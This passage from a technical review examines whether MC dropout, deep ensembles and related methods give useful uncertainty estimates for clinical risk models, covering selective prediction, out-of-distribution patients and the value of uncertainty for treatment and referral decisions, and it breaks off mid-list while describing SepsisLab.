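An improving curve is not enough to show that MC dropout or an ensemble has added anything. If the predicted risks are correct, no score finds misclassified patients better than the risk's closeness to 50%, which a single network already provides. A fair test needs a second curve that ranks patients by how close the single network's predicted risk is to 50%. Disagreement between dropout passes or ensemble members can improve on that ranking only where the predicted risks are wrong.

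This baseline is hard to beat. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) compared three scores computed from deep ensembles, again on images. Ranking by the probability of the likelier label gave the best AURC, 0.031, compared with 0.036 for the variance between members and 0.045 for mutual information. Mutual information was the study's prespecified main score because it represents disagreement, but it was clearly the worst of the three at finding errors.

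Recalibration can also change the curve. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) notes that temperature scaling leaves the ranking by uncertainty unchanged. Platt scaling, which multiplies every logit by α and then adds β, can change the ranking because adding β changes which patients are closest to 50%. If α is positive, the AUROC over the full set of patients stays the same, but the AUROC over those who remain after some have been removed can change.

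### When few patients die

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 patients exactly the right risks.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 |
| 30% | 150 | 45 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 |

The 200 patients whose risks are closest to 50% are those with risks of 30% and 60%. Removing them halves the error rate but sharply lowers the AUROC, because the remaining patients all have low risks and are harder to tell apart.

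With balanced class weights, the four predicted risks would become 14%, 46%, 77% and 92%. Patients with a true risk of 10% would then have the predicted risk closest to 50%, at 46%. Removing 200 of these patients would barely change the error rate but would raise the AUROC.

| | All patients | Without the 200 closest to 50% | Without the 200 closest to 50% after class weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
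| Death rate | 11.5% | 5.0% | 11.9% |
| Error rate, predicting the likelier outcome | 10.5% | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

This example has no epistemic uncertainty. The AUROC rises or falls depending only on which part of the risk scale we remove.

On the 48-hour mortality task, Meijerink and colleagues compared a deep ensemble and MC dropout with a single network, and bootstrapped logistic regressions with a single regression. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted or mean risk. Without class weighting, every method's AUROC got worse as the most uncertain patients were removed, although the ECE stayed very low throughout. Meijerink and colleagues explain that the models mostly learned to recognise survivors with high certainty, so the removed group contained a large share of the patients who died.

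With class weighting, the most certain predictions included a fairly balanced mix of deaths and survivals, and the AUROC rose as uncertain patients were removed. It rose more for the ensembles than for the single models, although both started with about the same AUROC. Meijerink and colleagues take this as a sign that the ensembles capture some epistemic uncertainty. But their uncertainty score depends only on the mean risk, so the experiment doesn't show that disagreement between ensemble members adds anything to the mean.

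Meijerink and colleagues think a hospital is unlikely to exclude more than 20% of patients, and at that level the ensembles were only slightly better than the single models. They conclude that it might be reasonable in practice to use the single network's own uncertainty. That seems right for this task, because an ensemble needs more training.

Removing the most unusual patients, identified using a separate network trained to reconstruct patient records, slightly lowered the AUROC. This is probably because some of these patients are extremely sick and therefore easy to classify.

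Class imbalance can remove the benefit of selective prediction. *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology* (2022) tested this on images of tissue slides. The confident predictions were better than those of an ordinary model when there was one case of the rarer class for every three of the other and at least 200 slides, but not when there was one for every ten. The mortality task lies between these ratios, with about one death for every 6.6 survivors.

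### Disagreement among patients with the same predicted risk

Mutual information tends to be higher when the mean predicted risk is near 50%, so a curve based on it mixes the effect of disagreement with the effect of the predicted risk. Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects on the 48-hour mortality task in *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*.

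The study combined the best 33 transformers from a search over settings such as model size into an ensemble, which had an AUROC of 0.868. A single transformer with two Bayesian layers, whose weights follow learned distributions, had an AUROC of 0.862. The study did not test MC dropout.

For each model, they removed the most uncertain half of the patients and measured the change in AUROC. They then repeated the test with the link to predicted risk removed:

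1. Sort the patients into bins by predicted risk.
2. Within each bin, replace the uncertainty scores with evenly spaced values from lowest to highest, keeping the patients in the same order.
3. Remove the patients with the highest new values.

Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of about 10% and another 100 have one of about 40%. Removing the half with the highest raw mutual information might remove nearly everyone in the 40% group. After the scores are replaced, removing half takes out the 50 patients with the most disagreement in each group. The mix of predicted risks stays the same, so any change in AUROC must come from disagreement.

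These are the changes in AUROC, averaged over eight test results from four splits of the data:

| Score | 33 transformers | Bayesian layers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | +0.075 | +0.073 |
| Mutual information | +0.056 | +0.037 |
| Mutual information, link removed | +0.014 | +0.002 |
| Spread of logits | −0.056 | −0.092 |
| Spread of logits, link removed | +0.006 | −0.003 |

Predictive entropy, which does not measure disagreement, helped most. Removing the link between mutual information and predicted risk eliminated three quarters of the ensemble's gain from mutual information and nearly all of the gain for the Bayesian layers. The ensemble's remaining gain, 0.014, is about as large as the standard deviation of its AUROC across the eight results, 0.011. Using the logit spread worsened performance because the networks' logits differed most for confident predictions, so the test removed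 the easiest patients first.

Removing patients by entropy raised the AUROC in Lindenmeyer and colleagues' results, which is puzzling because Meijerink and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC on the same task unless they used class weighting. Lindenmeyer and colleagues report good calibration and don't mention class weighting. Their result would make sense if the scores came from models trained on balanced outcomes. The rows with the link removed depend much less on whether the outcomes were balanced, because they compare patients with similar predicted risks.

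Lindenmeyer and colleagues conclude that disagreement has no effect on finding uncertain samples. This goes too far, because AUROC can miss errors that cancel out. Take 200 patients with a predicted risk of 30%:

| Disagreement | Patients | True risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| High | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| High | 50 | 50% | 25 |

Here disagreement identifies exactly the 100 patients whose predicted risk is wrong by 20 percentage points. But 30 patients are expected to die in each half, so removing the high-disagreement half leaves the predicted risks and the death rate unchanged. The AUROC, Brier score and ECE also stay the same. Any measure that uses only predicted risks and outcomes would fail to detect these errors.

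The test can detect a different kind of error. If patients with high disagreement died at much the same rate whether their predicted risk was 5% or 40%, removing them would raise the AUROC. The small changes in AUROC are therefore good evidence that, at a given predicted risk, the models ranked these patients almost as well as the others. They don't show whether disagreement identifies errors that cancel out, with predicted risks too high for some patients and too low for others. Testing that would require knowing the true risks, for example by simulating outcomes for real patient records.

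The result also may not apply to every ensemble, because the 33 members were the best models found in a search and differed in size. Lindenmeyer and colleagues also draw conclusions about unfamiliar patients, but the patients they removed were ordinary test patients from the benchmark.

### Selective AUROC and inflated risks

The study that combined records with chest X-rays also measured selective AUROC, the average AUROC as the share of patients removed rises from 0% to 99%. It ranked patients by predictive entropy and introduced a method of its own, MedCertAIn. This trains a Bayesian version of the network to be uncertain about corrupted inputs and about patients whose record and X-ray seem not to match. The comparison also included DrFuse, an ordinary single network that combines the record and X-ray in a different way. These are the results for death in hospital:

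| Method | AUROC | Selective AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.819 | 0.659 | 3.2 |
| One network with temperature scaling | 0.820 | 0.657 | 3.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.819 | 0.657 | 3.5 |
| MC dropout | 0.822 | 0.681 | 3.6 |
| DrFuse | 0.817 | 0.785 | 8.9 |
| MedCertAIn | 0.835 | 0.857 | 4.3 |

The ensemble did no better than one network, and MC dropout did slightly better. For the first four methods, the selective AUROC was far below the AUROC for all patients. Their uncertainty scores could still be useful, because the AUROC can fall this way even when every risk is correct. In the example of 1,000 patients, removing those with risks closest to 50% lowered it from 0.83 to 0.70.

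DrFuse beat both MC dropout and the ensemble on selective AUROC, although it makes only one prediction per patient and has by far the worst calibration. This is possibly because it overestimates risk, which would move its predictions for average-risk patients closer to 50%, as class weighting does. MedCertAIn's training also pushes some predictions towards 50%, which could explain part of its large gain. Recalibrating every model, or ranking patients by how close they are to the average risk, would show how much of the gain remains.

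MedCertAIn has the best Brier score, 0.100 against 0.102 for the first four methods, so its predictions are at least slightly better overall. Selective AUROC gives equal weight to removing 10% of patients, which a hospital might do, and removing 99%, which leaves about 12 patients in the test set.

### A rising curve with no baseline

MacRae and colleagues also removed patients whose predictions were uncertain, using MC dropout with 50 passes and ensembles of ten networks. Both methods were more accurate on the half of patients with the more certain predictions, for all four outcomes. For difficulty swallowing, accuracy rose from about 80% to over 90%.

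The paper doesn't show the same curve for the single network, so it is unclear how much MC dropout and the ensembles contributed. Some improvement is expected from any model whose predicted risks are roughly right, because removing predictions near 50% raises accuracy. Predicting that no patient will have difficulty swallowing would be about 78% accurate, since 22% had difficulty. The results show that the uncertainty scores are informative, but not that they are more informative than a single network's predicted risk.

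Entropy and variance tracked accuracy more consistently than mutual information, which was erratic. MacRae and colleagues attribute the erratic results to subtracting one entropy from another, which amplifies sampling noise. They recommend against using mutual information to predict outcomes like these.

Retraining the models on progressively more patients should lower epistemic uncertainty, but variance and mutual information fell only for the ensemble predicting dry mouth. Entropy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The spread of MC dropout's predictions did not shrink, which fits the argument that a fixed dropout rate largely determines that spread. For the other ensembles, the training sets may have been too small, with at most a few hundred patients for two of the outcomes.

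### When the outcome is a measured number

Errors are easier to study when the outcome is a number, because researchers can measure how far off each prediction is. Tan and McBeth (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, forecast the blood glucose of 25 people with type 1 diabetes from sensor readings and records of insulin, meals and heart rate. They trained on the first 60% of each person's data and tested on the last 20%, so every test patient was also in the training data.

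They compared MC dropout with evidential regression, which trains one network to output a distribution, including its width, for each forecast. The table gives results for forecasts 30 minutes ahead. The correlation is between the uncertainty score and the size of the error. The calibration error is the average gap between how often intervals should contain the true value and how often they do.

| Network | Correlation, MC dropout | Correlation, evidential | Calibration error, MC dropout | Calibration error, evidential |
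|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| GRU | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Transformer | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

MC dropout was overconfident, and its spread was only weakly related to its errors. Even a Bayesian linear model's spread had a correlation of 0.48 with its errors, though its intervals were too wide. MC dropout's overconfidence is partly a result of the design, because its intervals came only from the spread of the passes and left out the noise in glucose itself, as in Kompa and colleagues' experiments. Allowing for the same amount of noise in every forecast would widen the intervals but not change their order, so the weak correlation would remain. Tan and McBeth didn't test ensembles.

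Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026) report an even weaker result from heart ultrasound videos in *The segmentation ceiling*. Their network estimated the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. They ran 20 passes with 50% dropout in the last layer only, and the standard deviation of the passes had almost no correlation with the error. A single network trained to predict its own error variance did better, with a correlation of 0.29. Its intervals were meant to contain about 95% of the true values but contained only 74%. One scaling factor, fitted on validation patients, raised this to 93%. The network's average error was somewhat larger, at 4.5 percentage points compared with 4.1.

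In both studies, a single network that estimates the noise in each case did better than MC dropout. A network that predicts death already estimates this noise, because its predicted risk determines the variance of the outcome. This helps explain why the predicted risk is such a strong baseline for finding errors.

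## Can the methods recognise patients unlike those they were trained on?

Most of the evidence so far comes from test patients who resemble the training patients. But a ward may start admitting people with a new disease, or a new monitor may record in different units. A patient who comes from a different population than the training patients, or whose data were recorded differently, is called out-of-distribution (OOD). *BEDS-Bench* (Avati, 2021) evaluated several learning algorithms on clinical prediction tasks with OOD data, and all performed poorly. If predictions for OOD patients are unreliable, a good uncertainty score should be higher for them.

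### Creating unfamiliar patients

Researchers use three kinds of test:

- **Corrupted values.** They multiply one feature by 10, 100 or more in every test record, as a faulty sensor or a typing error might.
- **Held-out groups.** They leave one group, such as emergency admissions, out of training and then test the model on that group.
- **Other hospitals.** They train a model on one database, such as MIMIC-III, and test it on another, such as eICU.

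*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing test groups that a hospital could encounter. These may differ from the training patients in fixed traits such as age, in things that change during a stay such as ventilation, or in having a disease that is new or rare in the training data. Patients whom the developers excluded from the study are a convenient source, because the model was not trained on them.

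The usual measure of success is again an AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen OOD patient has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary test patient. We call this the detection AUROC, to distinguish it from the mortality AUROC, which measures how well the model predicts death. A detection AUROC of 0.5 means the score separates the two groups no better than chance. Below 0.5, the model tends to be more certain about the OOD patients than about the ordinary ones.

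### Why ensembles looked promising

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared MC dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several other methods on increasingly distorted data. Their test on advertising clicks is the closest to patient records, because it has a yes-or-no outcome and a mix of numbers and categories. They gave each category a probability of being replaced with a random one, and gradually raised that probability. Ensembles had the best AUROC and Brier score at most levels of distortion, although MC dropout had a better Brier score once the probability passed 60%. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted data, gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

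Ensembles also did best on distorted photographs and on text from unfamiliar discussion groups. Dropout only in the last layer gave less uncertainty on unfamiliar data than dropout throughout the network, which is another reason to doubt methods that vary only the head of a clinical model. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the distortion increased, but Ovadia and colleagues concluded that ensembles were the most robust and that five members might be enough.

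These results mainly show how good the predictions remain when records are distorted. An ensemble could keep the best Brier score on distorted records without giving them higher uncertainty than ordinary ones. Meijerink and colleagues also doubted that random categories are a realistic test for medicine, where a new group of patients is more likely to have new combinations of plausible values.

### The three tests on intensive care patients

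Ulmer and colleagues ran all three tests on their models for the 48-hour mortality task, including the MC dropout networks and ordinary ensembles with an AUROC of about 0.85. They tried to detect OOD patients using the standard deviation, predictive entropy and mutual information.

For the corruption test, they picked 100 features at random and multiplied them, one at a time, by 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Most of the models became more certain as the values grew more extreme, and their detection AUROC fell far below 0.5, even though more extreme values should be easier to detect. Meijerink and colleagues found the same when they corrupted 30 features.

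The two exceptions were the anchored ensemble and a Bayesian network. The Bayesian network predicted mortality on MIMIC-III with an AUROC of only about 0.63, so its wide spread probably came from a poor fit to the data.

Results for the held-out groups were similarly discouraging. The table covers some of the MIMIC-III groups, and its second column gives the share of features whose average differed significantly from that of the remaining training patients. The mortality AUROC is for MC dropout and the ordinary ensemble, which had nearly identical values.

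| Group left out of training | Features that differ | Mortality AUROC in the group | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 70% | 0.35 | Yes |
| Elective admissions | 64% | 0.88 | No |
| Emergency admissions | 59% | 0.74 | No |
| Kidney failure | 57% | 0.78 | No |
| Black patients | 51% | 0.85 | No |
| Thyroid disorders | 39% | 0.81 | No |
| Men | 30% | 0.85 | No |

Newborns were the only group that the methods detected. Detecting them was important because the models ranked them worse than random guessing would. Ulmer and colleagues were most worried about emergency admissions, whom the methods detected barely better than chance even though predictions for them were noticeably worse. A hospital might treat many such patients before anyone noticed the problem.

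Some of the other failures matter less. In a large group, even a tiny difference in averages is statistically significant, so a group can differ from the training patients on a high share of features without its patients looking unusual. Models trained only on women still predicted mortality in men with an AUROC of 0.85, and a hospital may not want a warning about every man.

In the third test, a plot showed little overlap between the features of MIMIC-III and eICU patients. MC dropout showed some ability to recognise eICU patients as unfamiliar after training on MIMIC-III, but not MIMIC-III patients after training on eICU. Both methods still predicted mortality with an AUROC of 0.87 when trained on either database and tested on the other, so the models ranked patients well by risk of death without recognising that they were unlike the training patients.

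### Why an absurd value can make a network certain

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved that this behaviour is built into ReLU classifiers. A small example shows how. Suppose that an ensemble has two members, and that each computes the logit from a single feature, the patient's lactate level x in mmol/L:

Member A: a = −3 + 0.5 × max(0, x − 2)

Member B: a = −3 + 0.3 × max(0, x − 1)

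The patient's true lactate is 2 mmol/L. If someone enters it in mg/dL by mistake, the recorded value is about nine times too high, close to the value in the third row of this table.

| Recorded lactate | Risk, member A | Risk, member B | Predictive entropy | SD of risks | SD of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 6% | 0.21 | 0.8 points | 0.15 |
| 6 | 27% | 18% | 0.53 | 4.3 points | 0.25 |
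| 20 | 99.8% | 94% | 0.14 | 3.0 points | 1.65 |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.0 points | 19.65 |

At 20, the predictive entropy is already lower than it was for the correct value. At 200, both members predict a 100% risk of death, and every score based on the risks is zero. The gap between the members' logits keeps growing, but the sigmoid turns any large positive logit into a risk of almost 100%.

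The proof extends this to networks of any size in three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible records into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logit is a linear function of the features.
2. The regions have no dents, so a straight line can't leave one and come back to it. If we keep increasing one feature, we must eventually stay in a single region for good.
3. In that last region the logit changes at a constant rate. Unless that rate is exactly zero, the logit heads towards plus or minus infinity, and the predicted risk settles at 100% or 0%.

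The predicted risk from each ensemble member or dropout pass levels off in this way, so the variance, predictive entropy and mutual information level off too, though not necessarily at zero. If member B's slope were −0.3 instead of 0.3, then at a lactate of 200 one member would predict a risk of 100% and the other 0%, and the mutual information would be at its maximum. An ensemble can therefore detect an absurd value when its members disagree about the direction of the effect. Members rarely disagree about the direction when a feature has a clear effect on mortality, because they all learned that effect from the same patients. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that anchored ensembles do better because the anchors make their members more diverse.

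A better score can help with only part of the problem. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide the variance of each outcome's probability by twice its mean, so that disagreement about rare outcomes counts for more. With two outcomes, the two scores add up to the approximation of mutual information given earlier. This helps when the members' predicted risks are small but different, but not when they are all 100%. Toure and Stephens also found that how a method produces its many predictions affects the results at least as much as the choice of score.

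The theorem concerns ever larger values of one numerical feature, so it doesn't cover categories such as the type of admission. It also doesn't cover recurrent networks like the GRU, whose bounded hidden state stops the logit from growing forever. But a GRU's units saturate, so its uncertainty will probably stop responding to extreme values too.

In practice, a simple range check would catch a lactate of 200 before it reached the model, and Meijerink and colleagues suggest handling such errors during data preparation. They also argue that a model that has learned that fever raises the risk of death is being consistent when it predicts an extremely high risk at 100 °C, even though that body temperature is impossible. The corruption test is therefore better evidence of how networks extrapolate than of a danger hospitals couldn't otherwise prevent.

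### Gaps between familiar patients

A range check cannot detect a patient whose values are all plausible but whose combination of values is new. MC dropout can be too certain about such patients, as Foong and colleagues proved for networks with one hidden layer. Ensembles can be too certain for a different reason. Their members' predictions are free to differ where there are no training data, but training tends to produce similar simple functions, which often give similar predictions there.

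*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* uses artificial data with two features to show that an ensemble can be confident about points unlike its training data. The researchers trained an ensemble of 27 networks of different sizes on two crescents of points, one for each outcome, and on a set of vertical stripes with gaps between them. They set an uncertainty threshold that 10% of ordinary test points exceeded, then created new points well away from the training data. The ensemble was confident in part of the space between the crescents, and almost none of the new points between the stripes exceeded the threshold.

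On another simple problem, Wilson and Izmailov's ensemble of 50 networks was appropriately uncertain in the gaps between the training data, so the failure isn't inevitable. But that ensemble predicted a continuous value. When the outcome is yes or no, the sigmoid can hide disagreement between the networks in a gap, just as it does at extreme values.

### Unfamiliar, or likely to be wrong?

The best reply to these negative results comes from Meijerink and colleagues, who also left groups out of training on MIMIC-III but tested whether high uncertainty went with poor predictions. Their ensembles gave clearly higher uncertainty for emergency admissions than for ordinary test patients, and lower uncertainty for elective admissions. The model predicted badly for the emergency admissions and very well for the elective ones. Most other groups had a detection AUROC close to 0.5, but uncertainty still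 tended to be higher for groups with worse predictions. Meijerink and colleagues argue that warning of poor predictions is probably more important than recognising every unfamiliar group.

That argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that the ensembles responded to unfamiliarity. The uncertainty score was predictive entropy, which depends only on how close the mean risk is to 50%. Patients with planned admissions are usually less sick than emergency patients, so a model trained on both groups would probably also give them risks further from 50%. Comparing the scores with those from a model trained on every group would show how much of the difference came from leaving the group out of training.

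The two studies' results also differ for emergency admissions, which Ulmer and colleagues' models barely detected. One possible reason is that Meijerink and colleagues used class weighting. A training set of only elective patients contains few deaths, so a model trained on it without class weighting might give nearly everyone a low risk and a low entropy. The training set is also small, because emergency admissions make up 87% of the cohort and removing them leaves only about 2,000 stays. This lack of data may partly explain the low mortality AUROC for emergency patients.

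Whether a hospital should flag unfamiliar patients or likely errors depends on what it does with the flagged patients. If a clinician has to review each one, flagging elective admissions would waste time, because their predictions were good. But the hospital knows this only because the researchers had the outcomes. For a new group, nobody knows in advance whether the predictions will be like those for the elective patients or those for the newborns. An error estimate based on predicted risks assumes that the predictions are roughly right, which is in doubt for a new group, so it seems safer to check for unfamiliarity separately, at least until the hospital has recorded enough outcomes to test the model on that group.

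### A network that keeps track of distance

One way to do this is to make the network's uncertainty depend on distance from the training patients. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* compares ensembles with a network of this kind, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It differs from an ordinary network in two ways:

- Spectral normalisation restricts the weights of the hidden layers so that patients who are far apart in the input stay far apart inside the network.
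- The output layer approximates a Gaussian process, as in Li and colleagues' version of BEHRT.

The weakness of the BEHRT version was that its earlier layers could give unusual and common patients the same summary. Spectral normalisation is meant to prevent this. On the crescents and stripes, SNGP identified all the new points as unfamiliar.

The researchers then built transformers for the 48-hour mortality task. The ensemble had eight members of different sizes, and for SNGP they averaged the results of four networks. Both had an AUROC of about 0.85. To create unfamiliar patients, they replaced varying shares of the tokens in a record with either random numbers or tokens from other patients. They flagged every patient whose uncertainty was above the 70th percentile for ordinary test patients.

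| | Ensemble | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Altered patients missed, random numbers | 1.62% | Under 0.7% |
| Altered patients missed, tokens from other patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |
| Ordinary test patients flagged | 30% | 30% |

Both methods did better than a score unaffected by the changes, which would miss 70% of the altered patients. The ensemble did far better on random numbers than the corruption tests would suggest. That could be because random tokens disturb many inputs at once, which may push the members' predictions in different directions, while a single huge value pushes them all the same way. The ensemble still missed some patients with more than half of their tokens replaced by random numbers.

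Swapped tokens are a more realistic test, because each token is plausible and only the combination is strange. SNGP clearly does better on them, but the threshold makes both methods look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose that 10 of a hospital's next 1,000 patients are as unusual as the patients with swapped tokens. The ensemble would flag about 7 of them and SNGP about 8, but each method would also flag about 297 of the other 990 patients, so only two or three in every hundred flags would be for an unusual patient.

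Some of the misses may be harmless. Swapping one normal heart rate for another hardly changes a record, and the researchers point out that such frequent measurements dominate the data. But some altered records may combine facts that could never occur together in a real patient. The transformers also weaken SNGP's main advantage, because neither the attention layers nor the averaging of tokens at the end preserves distances. The researchers didn't use the existing versions of attention that do.

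### Modelling the records themselves

A hospital can also leave the risk model unchanged and train a separate density model, which learns what ordinary records look like without using the outcomes. An autoencoder compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar patient. A normalising flow converts records into a simple bell-shaped distribution through reversible steps, which lets it calculate how probable a record is.

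Meijerink and colleagues' autoencoder had a detection AUROC above 0.5 for every held-out group and reliably detected corrupted values. In Ulmer and colleagues' tests, simple density models were best at recognising patients from the other database, but they also performed poorly on most of the held-out groups.

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) reports a larger comparison on MIMIC-IV and eICU. It tested single networks, scored by the probability of the more likely outcome, and distance scores, which measure how far a patient's vector inside the risk model lies from those of the training patients. It did not include MC dropout or ensembles. The table gives the detection AUROC for models trained on MIMIC-IV. Models in the care-unit test were trained on patients first admitted to the cardiovascular unit, and those in the age test were trained on patients over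 70.

| Method | eICU patients | Other care units | Patients aged 70 or under | One feature × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Normalising flow | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Distance in a residual network | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Probability, feed-forward network | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Probability, transformer | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

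The autoencoder and the distance score recognised eICU patients almost perfectly. This has limited use, because staff already know which hospital their patients are in. The features included the number of measurements, so the methods may have detected differences in how each database records data more than differences in patients' health. Such a detector could still alert staff when a software update changes how their hospital records data.

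No method could recognise younger patients. They may be too similar to older ones for any score to separate the two groups. If so, the low figures aren't failures of the methods.

The feed-forward network was far more confident about eICU patients than about patients from its own dataset, with a detection AUROC of 0.13. Reversing the score would detect eICU patients well but patients from other care units badly. The transformer was much less overconfident. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute this to its attention layers, which they say capture relationships between features better. A simpler explanation may be that transformers usually rescale each token's vector to a standard size, which stops one huge value from producing a huge logit. The ReLU results may therefore underestimate how well ensembles of transformers would perform, but none of these studies ran all three tests on such an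 ensemble.

### New diseases

Zadorozhny and colleagues tested density models on records from an Amsterdam intensive care unit. The risk model predicted death or readmission within seven days of leaving the unit, so it was meant for patients about to leave. A normalising flow trained on records from patients' last day almost perfectly recognised patients still four or five days from discharge as different. This would be a helpful warning if someone used the risk model too early in a stay.

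The flow also detected 130 COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 0.90, compared with over 0.70 for an autoencoder. However, the flow did about equally well on 140 patients who were only suspected of having the disease. It may therefore have recognised something else about these patients, such as how staff treated them or how a separate COVID-19 project collected their data. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' comparison, the same type of model had a detection AUROC of only 0.32 for other care units, so success with one group is weak evidence that a density model will recognise another.

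Density models can raise false alarms about the patients a risk model is meant to find. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a density model may treat new patients with the outcome as unfamiliar if few patients in the training data had it. Meijerink and colleagues' autoencoder probably did this with some extremely sick patients.

The most encouraging result for MC dropout comes from *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025), which used COVID-19 records from Mexico. The researchers updated a neural network with each quarter's data and tested it on patients from other periods. For each training period, they set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the MC dropout uncertainties and flagged any patient above it. Predictions for patients below the threshold were consistently better and hardly deteriorated over time, and the flagged patients accounted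 for most of the errors.

This evidence is useful because the changes were real and happened over time, as they would in a working hospital. It supports using MC dropout to warn of likely errors more than to detect unfamiliar patients. The baseline for comparison is again the single network's own predicted risk. The practical value also depends on how many patients exceed the threshold in later quarters. The threshold is set to flag about 5% of patients in the training period, but if it flagged half of all patients a year later, clinicians would have to make many of the decisions without the model.

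## Does knowing the uncertainty improve clinical decisions?

An uncertainty score helps a patient only if it leads someone to act differently. A doctor who must either treat now or not treat at all needs only the mean predicted risk. Knowing how much the predictions for a patient vary can help when the doctor has other options, such as ordering a test, waiting or asking a colleague.

### When disagreement should change a decision

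Patients A and B from the earlier example both have a mean risk of 30%, but the five ensemble members nearly agree about A, while their risks for B range from 5% to 65%. Suppose that treating a patient who has the disease counts as 1, treating one who doesn't counts as −0.25, and not treating counts as 0. If the true risk is r, the expected value of treatment is

r × 1 − (1 − r) × 0.25 = 1.25r − 0.25

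This is positive when r is above 20%, so 20% is the treatment threshold. The formula is linear in r, so averaging it over the five members gives the same answer as applying it to the mean risk. Treatment is worth 0.125 for each patient, so the doctor should treat both.

Now suppose that the doctor could first find out which member is right about B.

| True risk for B | Value of treating | Value of the better choice |
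|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.1875 | 0 (don't treat) |
| 10% | −0.125 | 0 (don't treat) |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 (treat) |
| 45% | 0.3125 | 0.3125 (treat) |
| 65% | 0.5625 | 0.5625 (treat) |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.1875 |

Finding out which ensemble member is right is worth 0.0625 on average, a quarter of the harm of one needless treatment. If the delay, discomfort and expense of a test outweigh this benefit, the doctor should skip the test and treat. For patient A, finding out is worth nothing, because all five members put the risk above 20% and the doctor would treat no matter which was right.

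How far apart the members' predictions are matters less than whether they fall on both sides of the treatment threshold. A third patient with predicted risks of 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% has a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, almost the same as B's, but the doctor should treat whichever prediction is right. A hospital deciding whom to refer would therefore do better to calculate this expected gain than to rank patients by standard deviation or mutual information. The gain is above zero whenever the members disagree about the best decision, and Dusenberry and colleagues found such disagreement for some patients.

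The calculation assumes that one of the five members is right and that each is equally likely to be right, but an ensemble doesn't guarantee either. If all five make the same mistake about A, the calculation assigns zero value to information that could be very useful.

Real tests also rarely reveal which network is right. A blood test adds a new fact about the patient, so it can reduce aleatoric uncertainty as well. A perfect test for the disease would let the doctor treat only the 30% who have it, which is worth 0.30 on average. The gain is 0.175 for both A and B. Disagreement between members doesn't measure this larger gain, and close agreement is therefore not a reason to skip a diagnostic test.

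### Simulated referral

Sending uncertain cases to a clinician helps only if the clinician does better on those particular cases. If a hospital refers a share s of its patients, overall accuracy changes by

s × (clinician's accuracy on the referred patients − model's accuracy on the same patients)

Suppose a hospital refers 200 of its 1,000 patients to a clinician for review, and the model's predictions would have been correct for 70% of those 200. A clinician who is correct for 90% of them would make 40 fewer errors than the model. If the clinician finds these patients hard too and is also correct for only 70%, the hospital has added 200 reviews without reducing the number of errors.

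Popat and Ive (2023) simulated both situations in *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*. They trained recurrent networks and transformers to recognise two mental health conditions from text, and estimated uncertainty with methods that included MC dropout and ensembles. For dementia, they used people's spoken descriptions of a picture and assumed that the human expert was always right. With the best ensemble, referring the most uncertain 10% of cases raised accuracy on the rest by more than three percentage points. This is another selective-prediction result, because any referral appears beneficial when the expert is assumed to be perfect.

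The second task was to recognise depression from 813 MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Several teams had labelled each summary, and they disagreed on roughly 10%. Popat and Ive took the majority label as the truth and the minority label as the simulated clinician's answer, which made the clinician about 90% accurate. An ensemble of recurrent networks was about as accurate. Referring the most uncertain cases to the clinician improved the ensemble's results on the remaining cases, but the combined performance of ensemble and clinician stayed about the same.

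They then changed the rule to refer cases with high model uncertainty and low disagreement between the human teams. The combined F1 score, which balances precision and recall, rose by up to 5.5% when they referred no more than a fifth of the cases. But the simulated clinician was wrong exactly where the teams had disagreed, and the new rule used those recorded disagreements to avoid referring such cases, so the improvement was almost guaranteed. A hospital would have to predict the disagreements, and Popat and Ive concluded that their 73 examples of disagreement were too few for reliable predictions.

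The finding of no change is more useful because it shows that an uncertainty score can flag a model's errors without improving the joint result.

### Choosing the next test

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SepsisLab*, used uncertainty to suggest which laboratory test to order next. Their LSTM predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within four hours. Many test results are missing early in a stay, so a separate network estimates each missing value and how far off the estimate might be. To choose a test, the system

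1. calculates how steeply the predicted risk changes with each missing value;
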